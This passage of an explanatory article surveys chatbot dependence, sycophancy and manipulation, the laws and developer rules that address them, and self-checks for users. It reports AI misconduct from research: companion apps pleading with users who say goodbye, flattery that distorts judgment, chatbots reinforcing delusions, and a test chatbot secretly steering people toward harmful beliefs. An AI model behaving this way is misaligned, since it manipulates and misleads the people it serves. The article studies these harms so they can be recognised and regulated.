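Secrecy may matter more for advertising than it did for basic income, because a voter can judge an argument about government payments without knowing who paid for it. When a chatbot tells a woman that one insurance policy suits her best, she may be unable to compare the policies herself and may accept the answer because she trusts the chatbot. If she learned that the insurer had paid for the recommendation, she would have good reason to look at another policy.

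## Where do developers and lawmakers draw the lines?

Lawmakers worried about paid recommendations can require a notice that names the insurer that paid. Flattery and emotional dependence are harder to regulate, because a company has to be able to tell from the rule which replies would break it. Developers face a similar problem when they write rules for their own models, but their rules can be vaguer because a model can weigh the circumstances of each conversation and nobody is fined when it misjudges one.

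### What developers ask of their models

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, a document describing how it wants the model to behave. Its test for acceptable reliance is what philosophers call reflective endorsement, meaning that people would approve of the habit after thinking it over. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it, so Claude should provide it. If the person has said they want to become a better programmer, Claude should take that into account. When people rely on Claude for emotional support, Anthropic wants Claude to give it and also help them find other sources of support.

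Claude usually has to guess what a person would endorse. The salesman who can't start an e-mail during an outage never told his chatbot that he wanted to keep that skill, probably because he never thought about it. Each of his requests looked as reasonable as the programmer's, so a chatbot could follow Anthropic's rule every day for a year and he would still be unable to start an e-mail without it.

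On manipulation, the constitution combines several of the philosophers' ideas. Claude may appeal to emotions only when the appeal is accurate and relevant, which is close to Noggle's standard, and it must not exploit psychological weaknesses. As a practical check, Anthropic adds that something has probably gone wrong if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone. This check catches hidden influence but would miss a companion chatbot that begs openly, which the rule against exploiting weaknesses would cover.

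OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, forbids the model to steer users toward an agenda of its own through psychological manipulation or by concealing relevant facts. It also tells the model not to flatter people. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section on respecting users' real-world ties, which discourages replies that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the model. This section addresses displacement, one of the symptoms on the addiction list.

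OpenAI published a test for emotional reliance the same month. It distinguishes healthy engagement from signs of exclusive attachment at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages showed possible signs of such attachment. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so that would be about 1.2 million people, though many could be false alarms. In deliberately difficult test conversations, an updated GPT-5 replied as OpenAI wanted 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the previous version.

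### Europe requires significant harm

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative systems since February 2025. Its main ban on manipulation applies only when three conditions are met:

- the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
- the techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behavior, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have;
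- the decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A second ban covers systems that exploit a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation, again only where both the distortion of behavior and the harm are serious.

The case of the shopper who bought a coat because a chatbot falsely claimed it was the last one meets the first two conditions. But she lost only the price of a coat, so Article 5 probably doesn't apply, and she would have to rely on ordinary consumer law, which forbids misleading customers about availability. Article 5 is more likely to apply to the widower's case. One lost hour of sleep isn't significant harm, but a year of pleas that kept him from sleeping and seeing friends might be.

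The words "aim or effect" matter for chatbots because they cover a company that never set out to distort anyone's behavior. The word "purposefully", however, seems to require intent. In its guidelines, the European Commission reduces this conflict by accepting that a system can learn manipulative techniques in training without its provider intending it. The Act resembles El-Sayed's definition of manipulation in taking account of likely effects, but unlike that definition, it excludes manipulation that does little damage.

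Draft rules from China's internet regulator, published in December 2025, deal with dependence more directly. They would forbid providers of humanlike AI services from designing them to replace social contact or induce dependence. Providers would also have to assess how dependent users are, remind them to pause after two hours of continuous use, and stop promptly when they ask to leave. The last rule would prohibit many of the manipulative replies to goodbyes found in companion apps. Assessing dependence would be much harder, since researchers with questionnaires and full transcripts can't yet do it reliably.

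### How California's rules changed

California's SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, began as an attempt to stop companion apps from hooking people. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an early version would have required reasonable steps to prevent chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals or encouraging them to use the chatbot more. This version borrowed from research on gambling, since slot machines also offer unpredictable rewards. An analysis prepared for the California Legislature also warned that messages such as "I miss you", sent to lonely people who had stopped using an app, could be emotionally manipulative and deepen dependency.

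Neither restriction survived the amendments. The California Legislature's final text, *Companion chatbots* (2025), requires companies to disclose that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would be misled, and to have a protocol for responding to users who mention suicide. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them to take a break every three hours of continuous use and take measures against sexually explicit material. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. The law still allows a companion chatbot to send "I miss you" every evening, provided that users know it is software.

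Lawmakers also passed a stricter bill in 2025 that would have kept children from companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of specified harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom vetoed it, fearing it would "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use, as ArcaMax reports. OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, then proposed a ballot measure, the *Parents Kids Safe AI Act* (2026), which would have prohibited manipulative design that creates emotional dependence in minors. The two halted the effort after other child-safety groups criticized it.

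The result was SB 1119, or Adam's Law, signed in September 2026 and named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that SB 1119 replaces SB 243's rules for minors, mostly from July 2027. Companies that let children use their chatbots will have to assess the risks before release, undergo independent audits, and turn off long-term memory by default. CalMatters reports that the law also limits how long minors can talk to chatbots, and that OpenAI supported it.

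The bill's definition of sycophancy is unusually careful. In the June version, which lawmakers later amended, a reply was sycophantic if it validated a user's preferences or desires "for the primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026) shows that companies had to prevent only *excessive* sycophancy, the kind likely to substantially impair the user's autonomy or choices. The definition resembles Klenk's question about why a reply was chosen, and the threshold for excess resembles El-Sayed's condition about damage to decision-making. The same version set default limits of one hour per conversation and two hours a day, which parents could change. Those limits are much cruder, since hours of use are a poor measure of dependence.

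### What twelve states have in common

By September 2026, twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots. All twelve require companies to disclose that the user is talking to AI and to have a protocol for users who mention suicide or self-harm, according to the lawyers Tobey, Carr and Atleson in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (2026). The laws of New York, California and Hawaii were already in effect, and the other nine were due to take effect in 2027.

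Ten of the twelve also had extra rules for minors, typically requiring "reasonable measures" against sexual content, emotional manipulation and designs that maximize engagement, such as awarding points for coming back. Connecticut adopted a stricter standard, much like the one Newsom had vetoed. It bars a company from offering minors a companion chatbot if the company could reasonably foresee that the chatbot is capable of specified harmful interactions. A company can comply with a reasonable-measures law even if its chatbot sometimes gives harmful replies. Connecticut's rule is far harder to meet, because nearly any language model can produce a harmful reply if someone tries hard enough.

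Most of these protections end at eighteen. The widower would get a notice that his companion is software, which he already knows, and a referral to a crisis line if he mentioned suicide. General consumer law can still protect adults. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that eight states sued OpenAI under such laws in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults.

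### New York's twelve forbidden features

New York's existing law had no special rules for minors. On October 28, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a second one, S9051B, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) lists twelve kinds of "unsafe" feature, which fall roughly into four groups:

- **Posing as a person:** suggesting that the chatbot is human, alive or has human emotions, or deceiving minors about what it is.
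- **Acting as a companion:** claiming a personal, professional or authority-figure relationship with the user; presenting personal opinions or emotional appeals; raising the user's emotions unprompted; or simulating companionship in other ways that the attorney general identifies later.
- **Pleasing and holding the user:** flattery or sycophancy; putting engagement ahead of safety guardrails; or using health or other personal information from an earlier session or from more than twelve hours before.
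- **Dangerous content:** promoting suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse; encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoidance of professional help; or producing sexually explicit material.

The law covers any generative AI system that holds an ongoing conversation in ordinary language, including general assistants such as ChatGPT, where people do most of their confiding. It exempts customer service bots and tools for research, efficiency or technical assistance, but only if they can't respond on other topics. Only the attorney general can bring a case under it, and penalties can reach $25,000 per violation.

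For most items on the list, the attorney general wouldn't have to prove that a teenager was harmed, became dependent or was manipulated, because New York treats relationship-seeking behavior as a risk in itself. The law is easier to enforce than Article 5 as a result, but it also covers a lot of harmless conversation.

### One compliment under the New York law

Leo, a hypothetical sixteen-year-old in Albany, pastes a history essay about a factory strike into a general-purpose assistant and asks for comments. The table shows how the law might apply to each part of the assistant's reply.

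| What the chatbot writes | Relevant feature | Likely result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "I love this essay, and I'm proud of you." | Human emotions; emotional appeals | Forbidden |
| "As your writing coach, I have one suggestion." | Professional or authority-figure relationship | Forbidden |
| "You're a gifted writer." | Flattery or sycophancy | Probably forbidden if the essay is ordinary; unclear if it is very good |
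| "Last week you told me that essays make you panic." | Health or personal information from an earlier session | Forbidden |
| "How are you feeling about this one?" | Unprompted question about emotions | Forbidden, unless Leo had raised the subject |
| "The second paragraph is the strongest, because it gives the workers' wages before drawing a conclusion." | Flattery; personal opinion | Probably allowed if it is true |

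The law doesn't define flattery. In ordinary English the word means excessive or insincere praise, and the last comment is neither, since it identifies something Leo did well and explains why it works. A court would probably accept the comment, but a cautious company might not want to take the legal risk.

The New York State Senate's first draft was narrower on this point. It prohibited flattery only when the chatbot put it ahead of the user's safety, so "You're a gifted writer" would almost certainly have been legal. The draft was stricter in other ways, such as barring chatbots from calling themselves "I" or "me".

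The rule on opinions applies even when Leo asks for one, because it covers prompted replies. But it covers only replies "framed as" the chatbot's own opinions. A chatbot that tells Leo "I think the ending is weak" might break the rule, while one that says "The ending is weak" probably doesn't, although the advice is the same. Much of the law could therefore change how a chatbot phrases a judgment without improving the judgment.

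The danger for Leo is a false judgment of his work. Suppose his essay is poor and the chatbot replies, in a flat tone, that it is ready to hand in. The reply claims no feelings or friendship, but Leo could get a lower grade and miss a chance to improve. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, approval in a machine-like style distorted people's judgment about as much as approval in a warm style. Only the ban on sycophancy would cover a reply like the one to Leo, and that ban is among the vaguest clauses even though it matters most for the quality of advice.

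California's June wording would treat Leo's case differently. Calling him gifted once wouldn't substantially impair his choices. A chatbot might do that if its praise for every draft led him to stop revising and keep coming back for more, but a prosecutor would have to show that engagement was the main purpose or effect. New York's clause doesn't require this proof, so it is easier to apply to both bad replies and harmless ones.

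A company could also dispute what counts as a "design feature". The law prohibits design features that generate the listed outputs, so a single compliment might not count. It is less clear whether a tendency to flatter that nobody designed, like the one in OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update, is a design feature. If it isn't, the law would not cover the most common source of sycophancy.

### Is the New York law too vague?

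The technology industry's main complaint was that companies couldn't know in advance whether they were complying. CCIA (2026), a trade association, asked Hochul to veto the bill, arguing that nobody can objectively determine when an output simulates a relationship or relies too much on flattery. It added that the ban on encouraging isolation might even cover public health warnings. CCIA quoted the flattery provision from an earlier draft. The provision lawmakers passed is broader because it omits the words about the user's safety.

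Critics outside the industry agree in part. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, told Levy that the law leaves unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The attorney general can clarify this through regulations, and consumer law has long relied on broad words such as "deceptive". But companies must comply from January 1, even if the regulations aren't ready. The law also doesn't specify whether each message is a separate violation. If it is, forty compliments could cost a company $1 million, which would give the company a strong reason to remove honest encouragement along with flattery.

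CCIA also wanted the law to protect only children under 13, the age limit in federal privacy law. That limit would have excluded many of the cases that prompted the law. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that at the signing, Hochul shared a letter from the mother of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot.

### Age checks for adults

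The law's protections for minors also inconvenience adults. A company may provide the twelve features only to people it has determined, by an approved method, not to be minors. *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that adults who want the features may therefore have to prove their age. An adult who refuses would get the chatbot without those features, as Leo would.

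Ticking a box that says "I am over 18" won't be enough. To limit the intrusion, the law requires companies to offer more than one way to prove age, including one that doesn't need a government document or that keeps the user anonymous to the company. Companies must also delete the information after the check, unless another law requires them to keep it. These protections help, but a woman who wants to discuss her divorce in private may still dislike having to scan her face first.

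Adam's Law gives companies a similar choice between checking everyone's age and applying its protections to everyone. For apps, Eichen and Leong expect that companies will usually be able to rely on an age signal from the phone's operating system, which is less intrusive than a separate check by every chatbot company. A company can also avoid most of the law's duties by excluding minors altogether, which some may find cheaper than building a safer product for them.

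### What could teenagers lose?

Many teenagers would notice the change. Popular AI cites a 2025 Common Sense Media survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17, in which 72% had tried an AI companion and 52% used one at least a few times a month. CCIA warned that a ban on personalization and emotional expression would eliminate adaptive tutors and special-education tools that use emotional engagement to motivate students. It also predicted that some minors would move to foreign or underground services.

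The warning about tutors is partly right. If Leo told the chatbot in September that he has dyslexia, it is not allowed to use that fact in October, so he would have to explain it again every time. Hochul said that chatbots would no longer be allowed to keep such sensitive information, but the law restricts only its use, so the company could still store it.

The law lets chatbots give more comfort than its critics suggest. It bans emotional content only when that content goes beyond a direct response to the user. If a girl writes that her friends have dropped her, a chatbot can still answer kindly and sensibly, as long as it doesn't claim to be her friend or to be sad for her. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who used warmer chatbots became more attached to them but had no better emotional health than people who used colder ones. Removing simulated affection may therefore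 do users little harm, though the trial included only adults.

It is uncertain whether teenagers would switch to unregulated apps. The law applies to companies outside New York if their users are in the state, but suing a small developer overseas is difficult. Supporters answer that waiting has drawbacks too. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* quotes the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, as saying that lawmakers could no longer tell parents they were "not taking the safety of their children seriously".

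### Does any of this work?

There is good evidence that developers can change what their models write. OpenAI's scores on emotional reliance improved, Anthropic halved sycophancy in conversations about relationships, and the companion app Flourish replied to goodbyes without manipulating anyone. But OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their own tests, and all three results describe chatbots' replies, so they don't show that fewer people became dependent.

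The evidence for disclosure, the rule that all twelve states share, is weaker. People have a right to know that they are talking to software, and a notice protects anyone who would otherwise be fooled. But disclosure probably won't reduce attachment or bad advice much. The Soulmate users who grieved for their companions knew that the companions were software, and in Cheng's experiment, telling people that a reply came from an AI did not make it less influential.

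ChatGPT has shown break reminders during long sessions since August 2025, and SB 243 requires them for minors every three hours. But the young adults who felt dependent in Milton's survey opened chatbots several times a day for short sessions, so they would rarely see one. Ruth, the school secretary, uses her chatbot for three hours a day, but work and choir practice break up that time. A reminder might help someone who has lost track of time at midnight, though it would be easy to dismiss.

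The laws are too new to judge. From July 2027, SB 243 will require companies to send California annual reports with the number of crisis referrals and a description of the protocols, but neither measures dependence. The June version of Adam's Law would have given qualified researchers access to anonymized audit data, which could be more useful. New York requires a website for complaints, which may reveal sexual content and encouragement of self-harm, but teenagers are unlikely to report a chatbot for praising their essays too much.

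## How can people check their own use?

Most of the new legal protections cover only people under eighteen, so adults largely have to judge their own chatbot use. The criteria and experiments suggest eight checks, four for dependence and four for manipulation. Researchers have tried some of these checks on people or chatbots, but the rest are based only on definitions or surveys.

| Check | What it can detect | Tested or inferred |
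| --- | --- | --- |
| Go without chatbots for a set time | Tasks or feelings the person can't manage alone | Tested as a break, not as a diagnosis |
| See whether use has shifted toward managing feelings | A change in what the chatbot is for | Inferred from surveys |
| List what chatbot use has displaced | Lost sleep, hobbies or company | Inferred from trials and users' accounts |
| Try a valued task unaided | A skill that has faded or never formed | Tested in experiments, not as a self-check |
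| Give the chatbot the other side's account | Agreement with whoever is asking | Tested on chatbots |
| Ask who gains | A conflict of interest | Inferred |
| Say goodbye and see what happens | Pressure to stay | Tested on companion apps |
| Ask whether the influence would survive full disclosure | Hidden aims and methods | Tested with real disclosure; inferred when the user has to imagine it |

A bad result on any of these checks is a reason to look more closely at a habit. It isn't a diagnosis, and a good result doesn't prove the habit is harmless.

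### Checks for dependence

The main question on the reliance scale is what happens when the AI is unavailable, and the most direct way to answer it is to go without a chatbot. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* with 625 American ChatGPT users, most of whom used it mainly for practical tasks. They randomly assigned people to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen, and a browser extension blocked more than thirty such services.

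Compared with the others, people who stopped using AI for two weeks became less lonely by about 0.10 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. They also met more people face to face. About 8% described asking friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. Their mood and working hours did not detectably change. They were still less lonely two weeks after the break, though by then nearly 30% of the participants had stopped responding.

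The trial suggests that a break can do some good, but not that it can show who is dependent. All the participants had agreed beforehand to stop for $40 a week, so people who couldn't face stopping probably never joined.

A break can give a falsely reassuring result too. For *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues asked ten heavy users in South Korea to go without language models for four days and keep a diary. Some put off tasks until the study was over, and one student said she wouldn't have taken part if she had had a coding assignment to do. A useful break therefore covers an ordinary week and includes a task the person usually gives to the chatbot. The person can note whether each task went as usual, took longer, was postponed or couldn't be done. Taking longer is only an inconvenience, but repeatedly putting off a task until the chatbot is available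 again suggests dependence. Anyone who relies on a chatbot because of a disability, or to cope with thoughts of self-harm, should arrange other help before stopping.

People can compare this month's conversations with those from six months ago to see whether they now use AI more to manage their feelings. In the one-year follow-up by Suh and colleagues, emotional use accounted for more of people's later problems than frequency of use did. But a shift toward emotional use may be a sensible response to a bereavement. Emotional use can also be hard to spot in a chat history, because someone may ask for help with a report mainly to calm their dread of their boss.

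People can spot displacement more easily by comparing last week with an ordinary week from before their heavy use began. In the study by Shen and colleagues, a Reddit user who had long written fan fiction stopped because chatbot conversations took up all their attention. In the French trial, people who had daily personal conversations with AI ate more dinners alone. The comparison will catch a lost hobby more easily than small losses. People are unlikely to remember each question they would have asked a sister if a chatbot hadn't answered it first, although Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that such exchanges matter. People may also blame the chatbot for losses it didn't cause.

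People can check whether they still have a skill they value by trying the task without AI. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, people who lost their assistant solved fewer problems than people who never had one. Gradient Institute's *The Everyday Guide to Using AI Safely* (2026), written for the Australian public, advises people to keep practicing the skills that matter to them. But people need more than their own impression to judge how well they do unaided. The board-game players who got no reliable lasting benefit from an AI adviser still rated their own success higher. Someone who writes a letter unaided could ask a colleague to read it, or compare it with one from before they used chatbots. One bad attempt may only reflect tiredness, so several attempts are a better test.

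### Checks for manipulation

Gradient Institute also suggests asking a chatbot the same question from the opposing side. If it agrees both times, it is reflecting the user's view. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) ran this check on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, using a method from *ELEPHANT* (2025), a test of how far chatbots protect a user's self-image. Each of 1,000 conflicts from the Reddit forum about who was in the wrong had two versions, one told from the side of the person the forum had cleared and one from the side of the person at fault.

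DeepSeek cleared both people in 43% of pairs in its consumer app and in 82% through the interface that software developers use. ChatGPT, by contrast, cleared both people more often in its app, by 24 percentage points. Most published tests use the developers' interface, so they may not reliably show how the app on someone's phone behaves. That makes it more useful for people to run the check themselves.

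The check works best in a new conversation with memory switched off, so that earlier chats don't reveal which side is the user's. Writing both accounts in the third person may also help, since *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) cites research in which first-person opinions drew more sycophancy. But the user has to describe the other side fairly, which is hard in the middle of a quarrel. A consistent verdict can still be wrong if both accounts leave out the same fact.

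Some shortcuts don't work as well. Gradient Institute recommends starting a fresh conversation to see whether the advice changes, but a chatbot can be sycophantic in the same way every time. When Klem and Peters repeated their test three times in the apps, 91% of pairs gave the same result each time. Asking "Are you sure?" can make a model abandon a correct answer. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) found that telling a model not to be sycophantic can make it more so, although Cheng's team had some success with the phrase "wait a minute".

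Asking who gains from a conversation can reveal a conflict of interest. Someone choosing insurance can look for a notice that an insurer paid for the recommendation, and a companion app's owner may earn more when users chat for longer. The check fails when the user can't find out who paid. It can also raise false alarms, because a company can profit from giving good advice. And it misses flattery that nobody planned.

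People can more easily observe what happens when they try to leave a chat. They can say goodbye, read the reply and notice how long they stay. In De Freitas and colleagues' test, five of six companion apps sometimes replied to goodbyes manipulatively. One polite reply doesn't show that an app avoids manipulation, because even the worst app used no such tactic in about four out of ten replies. The check is also less useful for a general assistant, which may give slanted advice without ever pleading with users to stay.

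Finally, a user can ask whether an influence would still work if the chatbot openly stated its aim and method. Anthropic's constitution sets Claude a similar test. If a companion chatbot wrote that it was pleading because pleas make people stay longer, few people would stay. Marta's chatbot, by contrast, could say that it mentioned the time because she was making mistakes, and its advice would be just as good. However, users rarely know the real aim and have to guess.

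### What happens when software exposes the tactics?

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* describes an experiment with an interface that alerts people to possible manipulation. In it, 488 Americans sought everyday advice, for example about money, from a chatbot that secretly steered them toward something harmful. About half used an ordinary chat window. The others used the interface, called DISARM, which showed a notice after the third reply that the chatbot could be manipulative. Labels under the chatbot's replies then identified the kind of pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Clicking on a reply highlighted the relevant phrase, named the tactic and described the hidden aim it might serve.

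People with the ordinary window moved 15.3 points toward the harmful belief on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 3.3 points for people with DISARM. Both groups became about 11 points more confident in their answers, so feeling sure was not evidence that the chatbot hadn't influenced someone's judgment.

Even with the labels, people questioned the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5% of their messages. In about 40% they carried on without pushing back, and people who did this more often tended to shift further. They may have been easier to persuade from the start, so the trial doesn't show that arguing back protects anyone.

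The labels were reliable because the chatbot had to record its tactic and aim before writing each reply, and DISARM displayed that record. A company with something to hide would not provide such a record. When the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text alone, their software agreed with human readers little more than by chance, and the readers agreed only moderately with each other. The trial also had no honest chatbot, so it can't show how much good advice people would reject because of a false label. Part of the benefit may have come from the opening warning rather than the labels.

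Cognitive forcing makes people stop and think before they see or accept an answer, as checklists do in medicine and aviation. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people had to consider why an AI's suggestion might be wrong. They over-relied on the AI less often than people who only got explanations of its suggestions. People often found the most effective versions frustrating, so few would probably keep using them by choice. A user can imitate the method by writing down their own answer before asking for the chatbot's, though it is only an inference that this would help.

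The evidence for literacy training is weaker. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) found that students who depended more on language models were also more confident in their own abilities. This link was about a quarter weaker among students with high AI literacy than among those with low. But the more literate students also credited heavy use with a bigger boost to their originality. This was a survey, so it can't show what effect a literacy course would have.

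### Three people try the checks

Nadia, an invented programmer, has a chatbot open nine hours a day. Sharma and colleagues exclude extensive technical use from their signs of dependence, so her hours are weak evidence of it. Her employer expects her to use the chatbot, which rules out a two-week break, but she can fix one bug a week without it. If she can still fix the bug but needs an afternoon instead of twenty minutes, the chatbot is a convenience. If she can't follow code she submitted last month, she resembles the junior developer in Oh and colleagues' study who called himself "a developer who can't even catch a bug".

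How much that matters depends on the job. A graduate student in the same study decided that she was a researcher, not a developer, and didn't need to learn to code without help. Nadia has more to lose because her job requires her to notice when code is wrong. She has less reason to worry about manipulation until the chatbot recommends something that costs money, such as a hosting service sold by the company that makes the chatbot. She can then ask who gains from the recommendation and have the chatbot make the case for a competing service.

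Owen, another invented example, asks a chatbot what to write before nearly every message to his girlfriend and sends its text unchanged. Sharma and colleagues classify requests for reassurance or permission as handing over decisions, not as dependence. He might therefore get through a two-week break from the chatbot without distress and miss the problem. A better check is to write the next message before opening the chatbot. He can send it if he knows what he wants to tell her and only the wording is clumsy, but a more polished script won't help if he doesn't know what he feels.

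Owen should also give the chatbot his girlfriend's account of their last argument, in a new conversation. Asking follow-up questions in the old one may not help. *Sweet Talkers* (Choi, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested two models with 2,400 requests for romantic advice, following each reply with a short question such as "Are you sure?". By the researchers' ratings, GPT-5 Mini challenged the user in about 22% of first replies and 17% of second ones, while Gemini 3 Flash stayed at about 34%. Many of the imaginary users had done nothing that called for a challenge, so GPT-5 Mini's drop is stronger evidence than the low rates.

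Owen's use of the chatbot also affects his girlfriend, so he can apply the disclosure check to her by asking whether she would mind learning how he writes to her. If he would hate for her to find out, he may be misleading her, regardless of how the chatbot affects him.

The widower's companion chatbot fails the goodbye check every night, and probably the disclosure check too if its pleas are meant to lengthen his sessions. He could close the app without saying goodbye or switch to one that lets him leave, but he would need nights without a chatbot to find out whether he depends on it. Stopping suddenly would leave him alone at the hardest time of day, so he might start by skipping it two nights a week, when his daughter calls at ten. If he sleeps well after those calls, he may mainly need company. If he still lies awake after a few weeks, he should see a doctor, who can look for depression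 or another cause.

His list of what the chatbot has displaced may be short, because he already spent his evenings alone. Just telling him to stop would be poor advice. But comfort from a chatbot can make people notice what they lack. One participant in the study by Nguyen and colleagues told a companion chatbot, "I feel really sad that I'm venting to an AI", because there seemed to be nobody else to vent to.

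### Why do self-checks miss influence that feels good?

People usually check things that bother them, so they are unlikely to check influence that feels agreeable. In the DISARM experiment, people without the labels moved 15 points toward a harmful belief and still rated the chatbot's good intentions at 5.0 out of 7. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices solved problems with two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other. Most didn't notice the sycophancy, and many who noticed a difference attributed it to how they had written their questions.

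True statements can also mislead when a chatbot selects the ones that fit what the user already thinks. In an experiment in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to work out a rule with a chatbot's help. Those who used an ordinary GPT chatbot became 5.4 points more confident on average. That chatbot behaved much like a version that the researchers had told to supply confirming evidence. A user could have checked each piece of evidence and found no errors.

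Knowing about sycophancy offers only partial protection against it. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a perfectly logical user who knows that a chatbot may be sycophantic, but not how often. This user quickly catches a chatbot that flatters too much. But when the chatbot is sycophantic between 10% and 50% of the time, the user still spirals into false beliefs more often than with an impartial chatbot. Real people are not perfectly logical, so the exact range means little, but occasional flattery may be harder to guard against than frequent flattery.

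It makes sense to tie checks to dates and decisions instead of waiting until something feels wrong. For example, someone could take a break from the AI every spring, and ask it for the other person's side before sending any message that might end a friendship.

### What do professional bodies advise?

The American Psychological Association (APA, 2025) advises people not to use chatbots in place of a qualified mental-health professional, though it accepts them as a supplement to therapy. Its signs of over-reliance are preferring the chatbot to human relationships, hiding its use, and spending excessive time with it. Time alone is a weak sign, as Ruth's three hours a day show, and people may hide their use because they expect others to laugh. The APA also tells people to seek professional help if their use interferes with life, work or safety, which is closer to the impairment that addiction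 researchers look for.

A newer APA guide similarly advises people to limit their use so that it doesn't interfere with sleep, hobbies, school, work or social life, according to APA's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals* (2026). The guide also recommends asking AI to challenge one's thinking, which is sensible but less reliable than it sounds because of how models can respond to instructions about sycophancy.

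APA also surveyed more than 1,200 psychologists. Among those whose patients had ongoing conversations with chatbots, 36% said patients were becoming dependent to some degree, and 41% said patients used chatbots to reinforce healthy ways of coping. These are percentages of psychologists, not patients, and only about 6% of those APA invited took part.

Syracuse University's *Safer Use of AI in Mental Health* is stricter. It recommends against using AI for emotional support but accepts it for the kind of general guidance people might seek from a friend. A student who is upset about a breakup could struggle to tell support from guidance. Syracuse and APA agree on two points that are easier to follow: people shouldn't rely on a chatbot in a crisis, and they should tell their therapist or doctor if they use one.

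### When should someone else be involved?

Another person's view is most useful when the chatbot has heard only one side or the decision is hard to undo. Ideally, that person knows something the chatbot doesn't, such as what the brother in the quarrel is like. An outside view also matters when only the chatbot supports a belief. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* found that 37.5% of the chatbots' messages in the logs it examined attributed grand significance to the user, and that the chatbots sometimes dismissed evidence to the contrary, so asking the same chatbot whether the belief is reasonable would be a poor test.

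Professional help makes sense when someone has repeatedly failed to cut down, when sleep, work or relationships are suffering, or when others fear that the person is losing touch with reality. Anyone thinking about suicide should contact a crisis line or emergency services at once.

Someone worried about another person's use can start with what they have seen. "You've missed choir three weeks running" is easier to discuss than "You're addicted to that thing", and nobody has to settle what addiction means. Asking what the chatbot provides also helps. APA notes that for some young people it may be the only outlet that feels private or safe, so confiscating a phone could remove that support without replacing it. APA advises parents to talk openly about benefits as well as risks, and to watch for changes in sleep, activities and social life. If someone suddenly starts repeating a chatbot's advice,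 APA suggests discussing where the advice came from.

We can only infer how best to start such a conversation. In the trial with first-year students, texting another student reduced loneliness but texting a chatbot did not, which is a reason to offer company along with concern. The widower's daughter could ask him what he and the chatbot talk about, and then offer to ring him on Tuesdays and Thursdays.
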